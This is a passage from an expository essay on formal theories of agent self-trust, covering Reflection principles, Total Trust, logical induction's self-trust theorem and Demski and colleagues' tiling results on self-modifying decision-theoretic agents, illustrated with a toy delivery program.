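Some readers of that discussion found the paradox hard to take seriously, since nobody can pass a task on infinitely many times. If the warehouse were due to close after 30 days, the last agent would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. The reply was that even in the infinite case, a person can see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so the formal agents lack something human reasoners have. Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to goals on which very late actions matter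 very little. For example, if pressing the button is worth £100 today and its value halves with each day's delay, leaving it to a successor is worth at most £50, so the agent presses it today.

A little doubt about its successors can also lead an agent to press the button itself, but only if pressing costs little enough. Suppose an agent gives its successors a 99.9 per cent chance of ever pressing the button. If pressing costs nothing, the agent does better by pressing it itself. But if pressing is worth £100 whenever it happens, and stopping work to press costs £1, the agent waits, because by its own estimate waiting loses only 10p on average. Its successor has the same beliefs and costs, so it waits too. Each agent is 99.9 per cent confident in successors that will never act, yet none has contradicted itself. After a month, an agent that checked the record would find 30 earlier decisions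 to wait, each a reason to lower its confidence.

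## Should an uncertain agent expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones?

The agents that leave the button for tomorrow rely on what their successors will do. An agent can also rely on what its later self will believe, and self-trust here means expecting those later beliefs to be accurate. The weather forecaster has good reason to trust her Friday beliefs, but someone about to spend the evening drinking has no such reason to prefer her judgement at midnight.

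In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that connects an agent's present beliefs with its later ones. Let Pr₀ stand for its probabilities now and Pr₁ for its probabilities at some later time. For any claim A and any number *x*:

Pr₀(A | Pr₁(A) = *x*) = *x*.

The vertical bar means "supposing that". If the agent supposes that it will later give A a probability of 0.9, on that supposition it should give A 0.9 now. Van Fraassen called this principle Reflection. It differs from the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors, which links a reasoner's probabilities to its beliefs about those same probabilities.

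### Today's probability as an average of tomorrow's

Suppose the delivery program gives a probability of 0.3 to the ring road being closed this afternoon. At noon it will read a traffic bulletin. It thinks there is one chance in four that the bulletin will raise its probability to 0.9, and three chances in four that the bulletin will lower it to 0.1. By the laws of probability,

Pr₀(closed) = 1/4 × Pr₀(closed | 0.9 at noon) + 3/4 × Pr₀(closed | 0.1 at noon).

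Van Fraassen's principle sets the two conditional probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, so the sum is 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3. The same calculation works for any list of possible later values, so an agent that obeys the principle has a present probability equal to its expected later probability.

The program therefore can't expect the bulletin to raise or lower its probability on average. If it did, it should already have changed that probability. It can still expect to become more accurate. The expected squared error of its present probability is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. At noon the expected squared error will be 0.09, whichever probability the program ends up with. But there is a one in ten chance that the bulletin will move its probability away from the truth.

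Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent thinks fair but that is bound to lose it money. Suppose the program breaks the principle by giving closure only 0.5 on the supposition that it will give 0.9 at noon. A bookmaker can then proceed as follows:

1. He pays the program 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the road is closed. They agree to cancel the sale if the program's noon probability turns out not to be 0.9.
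2. He bets that the noon probability won't be 0.9. He wins 10p if he is right and pays 30p if he is wrong. The program accepts this as fair, since it gives 0.9 one chance in four.
3. If the noon probability is 0.9, he sells the ticket back for 90p, which the program by then thinks is a fair price.

If the noon probability is 0.9, he makes 40p on the ticket and loses 30p on the side bet. If it isn't, he wins 10p on the side bet. The program loses 10p either way.

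### When later beliefs are worse

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which following the principle would be absurd. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who learns that she is about to take LSQ knows what she will later believe, so according to the principle she should already be 99 per cent confident that she can fly.

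In William Talbott's example, ordinary forgetting makes a later belief worse than a present one. A woman eating spaghetti knows she will eventually forget this dinner. She will remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten, so she will give a probability of 0.1 to having eaten it tonight. That belief will be reasonable given what she remembers, but it would be silly for her to adopt it while the spaghetti is in front of her.

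When van Fraassen (1995) returned to the principle, he remarked that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. Briggs accepts the examples and restricts the principle to agents that are certain of two things:

- **Sound updating.** Whatever the agent learns, its later probability for A will be the one it now gives A on the supposition of having learned that.
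- **True evidence.** Whatever the agent comes to be certain of as evidence will be true.

If such an agent supposes that it will later give A a probability of 0.9, this means supposing that it will have learned something true that makes A 90 per cent likely, judged by its present beliefs. On that supposition, it should give A 0.9. Briggs proves that this follows from the laws of probability, given some idealisations, such as that the agent knows its own present probabilities. The drug-taker fails the first condition if LSQ simply inflates her confidence, and the second if it gives her a false memory of God announcing that she can fly. The woman eating spaghetti fails the first, because forgetting isn't a way of learning from evidence.

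The restricted principle still has some force. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small university who believes she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should doubt hers now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, provided she expects to reason soundly from true and unmisleading evidence. This seems right, since how such discoveries usually turn out is already evidence about hers.

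A bookmaker can take money from the future drug-taker by buying a ticket from her today, for almost nothing, that pays if she flies, and selling it back to her tomorrow for 99p. This Dutch book works because she will be drugged tomorrow, not because her beliefs today are incoherent. Briggs calls her condition self-doubt, meaning that she suspects her beliefs are or will be incoherent. There is nothing wrong with that suspicion if she has good reason for it.

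Few agents are certain that they will always update soundly, so Briggs also gives a version for the rest:

Pr₀(A | Pr₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − *D*.

Here *D* is the amount by which the agent expects *r* to exceed the probability its evidence will support. In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. If he says "heads", the probability of heads should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but you will give it 1. *D* is therefore 0.05, and your present probability for heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95.

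The formula holds for any coherent agent because it follows from the definition of *D*, but it helps only an agent that can estimate *D*. People often know that they tend to be overconfident without knowing how overconfident they are. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, says that van Fraassen's original principle is about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. The agent must therefore still judge which changes are favourable.

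### Letting the later self decide

A later self can be worth trusting even when its probabilities aren't the ones to adopt. Suppose the delivery program now assigns probability 0.5 to the road being closed. It knows that at noon it will assign 0.9 if the road is closed and 0.2 if the road is open. If its noon probability will be 0.9, the road must be closed, so its present probability of closure conditional on that should be 1, not the 0.9 that van Fraassen's principle requires. Its present probability also differs from its expected noon probability, which is 0.55. Yet the noon probability will be closer to the truth in both cases, and the present program should prefer to let its noon self choose the route.

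The noon program could draw the same conclusion from its own probability if it knew exactly what that probability was, so it must be unsure what it is. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is not certain that its opinions are the expert ones. A later self is modest if it is unsure what its own probabilities are. Van Fraassen's principle, applied to a complete set of opinions, rules out deferring to any modest expert. Someone who supposes that the expert has a particular set of opinions is certain, on that supposition, that the expert has them. A modest expert with those opinions isn't certain of this, so the two can't agree about everything.

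Dorst and colleagues define deference in terms of decisions instead of agreement. An agent defers to its later self if, for every decision, it expects to do at least as well by letting the later self choose as by choosing any option now. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

Expecting no change on average is a much weaker condition. Suppose the noon program will assign closure a probability of 0.2 if the road is closed and 0.8 if it is open. The average is 0.5, the same as the present probability. But if someone offers an even bet of £1 on whether the road is closed, the noon program will take the wrong side every time. The present program would certainly lose £1 if it let the noon program choose, but it expects to break even if it picks a side itself.

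Dorst and colleagues also state what the agent must believe in order to pass their test. For a single claim A and any threshold *t*, it must satisfy

Pr₀(A | Pr₁(A) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

If the agent supposes that its later self will have at least a given confidence in A, it must be at least that confident in A under that supposition. The program whose noon probability will be 0.9 or 0.2 meets this requirement, because it assigns closure a probability of 1 on the supposition that the later probability is at least 0.9. The program that always favours the wrong side fails, because it assigns closure a probability of 0 on the supposition that the later probability is at least 0.8.

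Trust about single claims isn't quite enough, as Dorst and colleagues discovered with the help of a computer. In this version of their counterexample, a gamble pays £29 if the road is closed, loses £3 if traffic is slow and loses £13 if the road is clear.

| Whose probabilities | Closed | Slow | Clear | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program now | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −£0.26 |
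| Its later self, if the road is closed | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | £6.90 |
| Its later self, if traffic is slow | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | £0.30 |
| Its later self, if the road is clear | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | £0.60 |

The program passes the test for every claim about the road. But its later self will accept the gamble whatever happens, and the program expects to lose 26p by accepting it.

The remedy is to apply the condition to estimates of quantities, such as a gamble's payout, as well as to the probabilities of claims. If the agent supposes that its later self's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, its own estimate under that supposition must also be at least *t*. Dorst and colleagues call this Total Trust and prove that it is equivalent to wanting the later self to make every decision. Without Total Trust, there is some decision the agent would rather make itself. Suppose that in the cases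 where the later self values a gamble at £10 or more, the present agent values it at only £6. Offered a choice between the gamble and a sure payment just under £10, the later self will take the gamble in those cases, but the present agent would prefer the payment.

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the later self's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's present estimates on every reasonable measure of accuracy, as long as the measures cover estimates of quantities. So an agent that passes the test expects its later beliefs to be at least as good as its present ones.

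For an agent that defers to its later self on every question, the new condition and van Fraassen's principle are equivalent if the later self is certain to know its own probabilities exactly. The new condition is more permissive if the later self may be modest, meaning unsure of its own probabilities. The drug-taker still doesn't meet it, because she wouldn't want her drugged self to decide whether to jump off a roof.

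### Learning by thinking

Briggs's restricted principle covers agents that change their minds because they observe something new. But the delivery program might also change its beliefs overnight by working through calculations, without observing anything. Standard probability theory rules this out. It requires an agent to be at least as sure of a claim's consequences as of the claim itself, and every mathematical truth is a consequence of every claim. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal Bayesian must already be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

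In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors model a reasoner that improves its probabilities by thinking. They treat its beliefs as market prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 on some day, anyone may buy or sell its share that day for 60 cents. A slow process of deduction produces theorems, so people gradually find out what some of the shares are worth.

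The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its possible gains and losses depend on what its holdings would be worth under each way of settling the sentences that is consistent with what the deductive process has produced so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a procedure for setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

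This requirement alone produces much sensible behaviour. Suppose the reasoner can't quickly calculate distant digits of π, and it keeps assigning a probability of 5 per cent to claims of the form "the *n*th digit is a 7". If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader can buy every such share for 5 cents and make about 5 cents on each, on average. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep setting that price.

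Garrabrant and his co-authors also prove that a computer can run such a procedure. Their algorithm simulates the traders, gives each one a budget, and combines them into a single trader that would exploit the market if any efficient trader could. Every day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The maximum gain allowed is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, so the total never exceeds $1. Suitable prices always exist because the traders may change their orders only gradually as prices change. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no price at which it would neither buy nor sell.

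### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor comes to expect no change on average in its later beliefs. For a sentence A, the difference between its probability today, on day *n*, and today's expectation of its probability on a later day *m* shrinks to zero as *n* grows. This corresponds to the calculation with 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. If today's price stayed below the expected later price, traders could profit by buying now and selling later.

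As the program that always favours the wrong side demonstrates, that isn't enough for trust. The self-trust theorem goes further:

Eₙ[1(A) × Ind(Prₘ(A) > *p*)] ≳ *p* × Eₙ[Ind(Prₘ(A) > *p*)].

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Eₙ[…] | Today's expected value of whatever is in the brackets |
| 1(A) | 1 if A is true, and 0 if it is false |
| Prₘ(A) | The probability that the reasoner will give A on day *m* |
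| *p* | A threshold, such as 0.95 |
| Ind(Prₘ(A) > *p*) | A weight that is 0 if the later probability is at most *p*, rises steadily just above *p*, and is 1 once the later probability exceeds *p* by a small margin |
| ≳ | At least as large as, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows |

The weight picks out the cases in which the later self is confident of A. The left side is today's expectation of how often those cases arise and A is true, and the right side is *p* times how often they arise. Dividing both sides by the weight shows that, supposing it will later give A a probability above *p*, the reasoner now gives A a probability of at least about *p*. This holds even if the reasoner thinks today that A is unlikely. In the traffic bulletin example, a threshold of 0.8 makes the left side 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the right side 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2.

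The division magnifies the error. If the error is 0.001 and the reasoner expects to pass the threshold 25 per cent of the time, the guaranteed probability is only 0.004 below *p*. If the reasoner expects to pass it only 0.2 per cent of the time, the shortfall could be 0.5, and the theorem guarantees very little.

The theorem uses a gradual weight instead of a sharp threshold because some sentences refer to the reasoner's own later beliefs. Let A be the sentence "on day *m*, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, A is false, so the reasoner's probability for A conditional on that should be 0. A sharp threshold would require this conditional probability to be at least 0.5, so such a theorem would be false.

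In the long run, the later probability for this sentence will be extremely close to 0.5, and no efficient method can predict which side of 0.5 it will fall on. With a gradual threshold at 0.5 and a margin of 0.01, the weight is close to zero, so both sides of the inequality are close to zero and it holds. With a threshold of 0.48 and the same margin, the weight is 1 whether the later probability falls just above 0.5 or just below it. The sentence is true in some of these cases and false in others, and today's probability for it is about 0.5. The reasoner can therefore trust its later self in general and still recognise that a later probability of exactly 0.5 would make the sentence false.

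If we ignore its errors and gradual weights, the self-trust theorem has the same form as the condition for single claims in *Deference Done Better*. Both require that, on the supposition that the later self will have at least a certain confidence in a claim, the present self has at least that confidence too. Another theorem in *Logical Induction* extends the result to quantities between 0 and 1. If the reasoner supposes that it will later value a bundle of goods at more than 70 cents, its present estimate on that supposition is about equal to the later estimate it expects. This is close to Total Trust. But it doesn't show that a logical inductor would hand every decision to its later self. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to handing over every decision for coherent probabilities over finitely many possibilities, and a logical inductor becomes fully coherent only in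 the limit.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantees hold only in the long run, and they don't specify how long that is. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days doesn't stop it from being one, so its prices could be absurd for the first million days. The theorems also concern endless series of similar sentences, one for each day, from which traders can learn a pattern, so they guarantee nothing about a single question that an agent has to settle now.

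The known algorithm would be of little use to a warehouse anyway. Garrabrant and his co-authors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing power and may take a very long time to become accurate. It also doesn't make decisions, including decisions about which problems to work on.

A more basic limit is that the theorem does not cover agents that change their own reasoning procedure. A logical inductor updates its beliefs every day using fixed rules, so Prₙ and Prₘ come from the same procedure, run for longer to get Prₘ. If someone replaced that procedure overnight, the theorem would give the old reasoner no grounds for trusting the new one's probabilities on day *m*.

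### Why a rewrite can resemble a drug

Rewriting an agent's inference code, like taking LSQ, changes how the agent gets from evidence to belief, so Briggs's condition of sound updating can fail in either case. A rewrite could also damage the agent's stored records, which would be like the false memory of God's announcement. The agent may foresee the danger, as Ulysses did, but the damage to its program might be permanent, while Ulysses recovered once his ship had passed the Sirens.

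Suppose the delivery program assigns a probability of 0.3 to the ring road being closed tomorrow, and will be running new inference code by then. It assigns an 80 per cent chance to the new code being sound and a 20 per cent chance to its being faulty. If the code is sound, there is a one in four chance that tomorrow's bulletin will raise the program's probability of closure to 0.9; otherwise the bulletin will lower it to 0.1. If the code is faulty, the program will assign closure a probability of 0.9 regardless of the bulletin.

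The program will give closure a probability of 0.9 tomorrow if its code is sound and the bulletin is bad, or if its code is faulty. Each case has a probability of 0.2 (0.8 × 1/4 for the first). In the first case closure has a probability of 0.9, and in the second the program has learned nothing about the road, so the probability stays at 0.3. If the program supposes that it will give 0.9 tomorrow, it should therefore give closure only 0.6 today, the average of 0.9 and 0.3.

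The program can still expect tomorrow's probability to be slightly more accurate than today's, with a squared error of about 0.19 instead of 0.21. Whether it should leave a decision to its later self depends on the decision. Suppose diverting the vans would save £100 if the road is closed. In the cases where tomorrow's code would divert them, today's program expects the diversion to save £60 on average. If diverting costs £50, today's program should leave the choice to tomorrow's code. If it costs £80, tomorrow's code would still divert the vans because it would expect to save £90, but by today's estimate the diversion would cost more than it saved.

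The program could leave its later self a note to treat 0.9 as 0.6, but the new code would have to read the note and decide how to use it. Similarly, a person who has taken LSQ might dismiss a warning in her own handwriting because she thinks she wrote it before she knew she could fly.

A change in reasoning may also be an improvement. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering studying at William James University, where the professors think people may choose what to believe. She expects to leave 90 per cent confident that God exists. She might think the course would ruin her judgement, teach her about kinds of evidence she has been overlooking, or do a bit of both. If it is purely an education, then supposing she will leave 90 per cent confident that God exists, she should already be that confident. If it would ruin her judgement, she can ignore what she will come to believe.

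Briggs admits that this treatment can't cover an education that gives an agent good reason to doubt its updating rule. Under the treatment, the test of later beliefs is whether the agent will reach them in the way it now thinks right. A self-modifying agent with a poor rule would therefore count a change to a better rule as damage. A pill that made Yudkowsky's backward reasoners learn from experience in the usual way would look to them just like LSQ.

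## When does an uncertain agent have no reason to rewrite itself?

An agent that expects its later beliefs to be accurate may still want to control what its later self does with them. A man giving up smoking throws away his cigarettes because he expects to choose to smoke tomorrow evening, even though he will know all the relevant facts then. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. A property of an agent "tiles" if earlier versions of the agent would not prefer to modify later ones in any way that would remove the property.

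This kind of trust depends on which modifications are available. The delivery program might leave its noon self unchanged when the only alternative is a crude rewrite, but prefer to change it if a better rewrite becomes available.

### Why an agent might want to bind itself

An agent that maximises expected utility usually updates its beliefs on what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest average value. Choosing this way can give it a reason to rewrite itself, as a puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

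Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so the usual kind of agent refuses. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay expects to gain 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45 on average, while one that would refuse expects to gain nothing. An agent that knows about the offer before the toss would therefore like to rewrite itself into one that pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays the $10. It can still respond to its observations, because a commitment can have conditions, such as "if the ring road is closed, take the bridge". A policy is a list of such responses, one for each observation the agent might make.

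Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses responses one at a time. On observing *o*, the agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

E(*u* | I do *a* when I observe *o*),

where *u* is the agent's utility and E is the average according to its original beliefs. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and adopts the best one.

The two versions can disagree when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and presses green twice.

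A UDT 1.0 agent considers one press at a time, so it needs a probability *q* that its other press is red. If *q* is the same whichever button it presses now, green is worth $10 × (1 − *q*) and red is worth $5 × *q*. Red is better when *q* is above 2/3. At *q* = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent that starts with *q* = 0.8 presses red both times and gets $5.

If this agent could force its second press to be green, it could press green now and be sure of $10. So a UDT 1.0 agent sometimes has a good reason to rewrite itself, and any proof that it has none must rule out cases like this one.

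### Comparing whole policies

In their short proof for UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying action with a harmless one that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that could solder a new circuit into itself could also pretend to. So for any policy that involves rewriting, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. Under this second policy, the robot only pretends to solder, and the policy already includes the responses that the new circuit would have forced.

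The proof also assumes fairness, meaning that how well a policy does depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Penalising an agent for walking east is fair, since it could have walked in another direction, but penalising it for running on a particular kind of processor is not. Without some such assumption, the proof would have to cover cases like a customer who pays only programs that have rewritten themselves, which gives every program a reason to do so.

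Theorem 1 follows at once. Every policy that involves rewriting is exactly as good as its harmless counterpart, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. (It may be indifferent, so a designer who wanted it to stay as it was would have to add a rule for breaking ties.)

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent chooses its whole policy in a single maximisation, and its later selves only carry it out, so they don't really make any decisions for the earlier self to trust. The method is also impractical. A program with three possible actions in each of 100 situations has 3¹⁰⁰ policies to compare, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A powerful agent has to leave some of its thinking until the situation arises, and the Vingean principle requires it to trust choices it hasn't yet worked out.

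### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it considers each response while unsure about the others. By Theorem 2, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action either, given fairness and a further assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent actually follows, then each response in that policy, judged singly, is at least as good as the agent's actual response.

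The button-presser violates this assumption because a single green press looks worse than a single red one at *q* = 0.8, even though pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice.

Under this assumption, suppose the agent preferred a rewrite. Fairness implies that the harmless counterpart of its policy would be just as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that pretending to rewrite would be at least as good as rewriting, so the agent can't strictly prefer the rewrite. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent here trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of how it decides.

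Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from five narrower assumptions. The "argmax" in one of their names means the option with the highest value.

- Limited Self-Modification: a rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not another rewrite.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite, on the supposition that the agent was going to give the forced response anyway.
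- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent can calculate the best pair of responses to two observations. It expects to do at least as well if its second response is whatever this calculation gives as it would if it named the best pair outright.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the second response in the best pair is also the one that looks best when judged singly.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it always takes the action that looks best when judged singly, though it need not know which action that is.

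Here is a constructed example. In the morning, the delivery program chooses a large or a small van, and at noon it will choose the ring road or the bridge. It expects these profits:

| | Ring road at noon | Bridge at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Large van | £70 | £40 |
| Small van | £50 | £45 |

The ring road is better with either van, so Action Coordination causes no difficulty. Now suppose the program can, this morning, take the large van and also rewrite itself so that it must use the bridge at noon. The proof compares this rewrite with the best ordinary action in six steps, none of which lowers the value.

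| What the program is valuing | Value | Why it is at least the value above |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite | £40 | |
| The large van, supposing it will take the bridge anyway | £40 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| The better van, supposing it will take the bridge | £45 | The better van is at least as good as the large one |
| The best pair of van and road | £70 | The best pair is at least as good as any pair with the bridge |
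| The better van, supposing it will take whichever road is in the best pair | £70 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| The better van, supposing it will take whichever road looks best singly | £70 | Action Coordination |
| The better van, supposing nothing about noon | £70 | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The last line is the value of an ordinary action, so the rewrite can't be strictly better. The same steps work for any rewrite that Limited Self-Modification allows. For example, a rewrite that forced the agent to take the ring road would be worth £70, the same as the ordinary choice.

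Action Coordination is weaker than an assumption in an earlier version of the proof, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix. The earlier version assumed that learning one response would never change which action was best elsewhere. A program deciding whether to load snow chains would violate that assumption, because the best choice depends on whether it will take the hill road.

### How much trust the assumptions contain

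Demski and colleagues call their proofs sketches and criticise them. They think Faith in Joint Argmax is rather strong, because it requires the agent to know how good its later action will be even if it doesn't know what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

The example suggests a worse problem. Suppose the program hasn't finished its calculations and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will choose the bridge at noon. If its probabilities are coherent, the large van is worth 0.8 × £70 + 0.2 × £40 = £64. But Faith in Joint Argmax, together with the other two assumptions about the noon choice, requires the better van to be worth £70. The average is £70 only if the bridge has zero probability. So the program has to be certain that it will take the ring road if it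 takes the large van, and it could be unsure only between roads that tied for best.

A program with the 20 per cent doubt has a reason to rewrite itself, since forcing the ring road would be worth £6 more than leaving the choice open. A theorem about self-trust ought to deal with exactly this doubt, but the assumption excludes it. Theorem 3 therefore shows that an agent with coherent probabilities won't rewrite a choice it can already predict, except where options tie. The agent may still be unsure which observations it will make.

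One possible solution is to consider agents that have not yet had enough time to calculate coherent probabilities. Demski and colleagues think a realistic theorem has to describe such agents. Their proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's probabilistic logic could make sense of these expectations, but no computer can carry it out.

The limit on rewrites is also severe. Replacing the delivery program's inference code might change its response to almost every order, so Theorem 3 doesn't cover the rewrite the program was considering. The faster code was appealing because it reached conclusions the present code missed. The formal model leaves out this kind of benefit because its rewrites, which are certain to work, can only force particular responses and can't make the agent better at working out what to do.

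Demski and colleagues expect that others can loosen this limit a good deal, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. A permanent rewrite changes infinitely many later responses, either directly or by setting off an endless series of further rewrites, so the agent can never see all the consequences. After 30 days with new code, the delivery program has only 30 days of results, and the code might still fail on the 31st day or the first time two bridges close at once. A change that lasts a week is easier to learn about, since the program can observe the whole week and then try another change.

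### Stable but wrong

Suppose the program is certain that a bridge can carry 100 tonnes, but the bridge can carry only 10. The program expects to earn £200 by sending a 40-tonne lorry over the bridge and £170 by sending it the long way round. It therefore expects a rewrite that forced the detour to lose £30, and has no reason to make it. The program is stable even though the bridge will collapse under the lorry.

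The assumptions in the three theorems allow a mistaken agent to have no reason to rewrite itself, because every expectation in them comes from the agent's own beliefs. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to think highly of its choices, whether or not it is right about them. Yudkowsky's backward reasoners could be just as stable, as could agents using any other method that recommends itself.

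Stability also depends on who is judging. Demski and colleagues also apply their definition to people, asking when a person would have reason to want an AI system to be different. The delivery program trusts itself, but an engineer who knew the bridge's real limit would want to rewrite the program immediately, so she wouldn't trust it.

An agent can also be accurate without being stable. The button-presser that expects to press red, and does, is right about itself and the payouts, but it would still like to force its second press to be green. Similarly, the ordinary agent before Omega's coin toss may know exactly how the coin works and what its own future behavior will be, and this knowledge is why it wants to change that behavior.

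Updateless agents often respond to evidence much as other agents do, even though they act on their original beliefs, so they are less prone to being stable and wrong than they might seem. Demski and colleagues give a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin may be biased, and the agent first watches some demonstration tosses. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same tosses. The agent should then use the tosses to estimate the probability of heads, *h*, and pay if 100 × (1 − *h*) is more than 10 × *h*, that is, if *h* is below 10/11.

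If Omega instead averages over all the demonstration tosses that the agent might have seen, the agent should pay no matter which ones it saw. So an updateless agent acts as if it had updated, except where its original beliefs imply that ignoring the evidence is better. Being updateless doesn't help an agent whose original beliefs give no probability to the truth, such as the program that is certain about the bridge.

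An agent that commits itself while still working through its calculations would also be choosing more or less arbitrarily, because a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues call such a starting point "terrible". They would like the agent to let later thinking override its early beliefs, as it does with the demonstration tosses, but they don't yet know how to arrange this.

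Part of the difficulty is defining an observation when the agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's complete list of beliefs, but a sentence stating the whole list would be far longer than any sentence to which a logical inductor had assigned a probability by then. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified logical inductor that can handle such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that with a few more conditions it would support a better theorem, but they don't prove one.

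An agent that does rewrite itself may lose accuracy in another way. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict that Wang and colleagues identified in 2025 between rewriting to gain utility and remaining able to learn. If an agent keeps widening the range of hypotheses it can represent, a limited number of corrections may no longer teach it a general lesson. For example, if the delivery program became flexible enough to treat every order as a special case, 50 corrections to last week's routes might have no effect on this week's. The program could still estimate that each increase in flexibility was worth making for its utility.

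### Other attempts

Before *Understanding Trust*, researchers had tried to build probabilistic agents that tile. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists a preliminary attempt by Diffractor from around 2018. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains why he was not satisfied with results that rely on reflective oracles. An agent with such an oracle can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own later choices, so it never has to trust a choice it can't foresee. He also mentions a result for agents based on logical induction, but it covered only rival ways of acting that the agent could work out in advance, and only for a fixed number of steps.

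Demski followed *Understanding Trust* with another paper in 2025, *Communication & Trust*, which he describes in *Understanding Trust Project Update* as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat rewriting as a separate class of action with known effects, whereas the later paper lets the agent think that any action might disrupt its own computation. This suits an agent like Emmy in *Embedded Agency*, which has no clear boundary between changing itself and changing the world. For instance, if the delivery program sends a van to collect a new generator, the van might hit the power line to the program's computer.

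*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online manuscript with no named author and no sign of peer review, tries to repair the weakest assumption in Theorem 3. It lets the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount, and finds that the agent prefers a rewrite by at most that amount. In the van example, the program undervalues its noon choice by £6, so no permitted rewrite can look more than £6 better than the best ordinary action. Errors in the next two steps add to the total but don't multiply it.

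According to the manuscript, the average error shrinks to zero with enough learning. If the program's error were £6 on the first day, £3 on the second, £2 on the third and so on, the average over 100 days would be about 31p. One version of the argument requires the agent to keep trying every ordinary combination of actions for ever, including any that might wreck a van, though more and more rarely. It doesn't have to try irreversible rewrites, because the fairness assumption implies that it can learn their value by pretending to make them.

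If the argument is correct, it is an improvement, because the agent no longer needs to know the value of its best choice from the start. However, a low average error does little to prevent lasting changes. Suppose the error is £50 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero on all other days. The average still shrinks to zero, but on each of those days the agent might value a rewrite at up to £50 more than staying as it is, and one such day is enough for it to make the change. The manuscript also keeps the rule that a rewrite changes only one response.

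Others have continued to work with proof. In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) considers a program that can be asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate. A program is good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Because of the Löbian obstacle, a program that follows the obvious rule of accepting a successor only after proving it good cannot approve a copy of itself.

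Payor redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in the same sense. The program can easily show that it meets this definition, because its code accepts a successor only after finding such a proof. It never has to show that the proofs are reliable. This is close to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two-part rule, and Payor says that the idea is not new.

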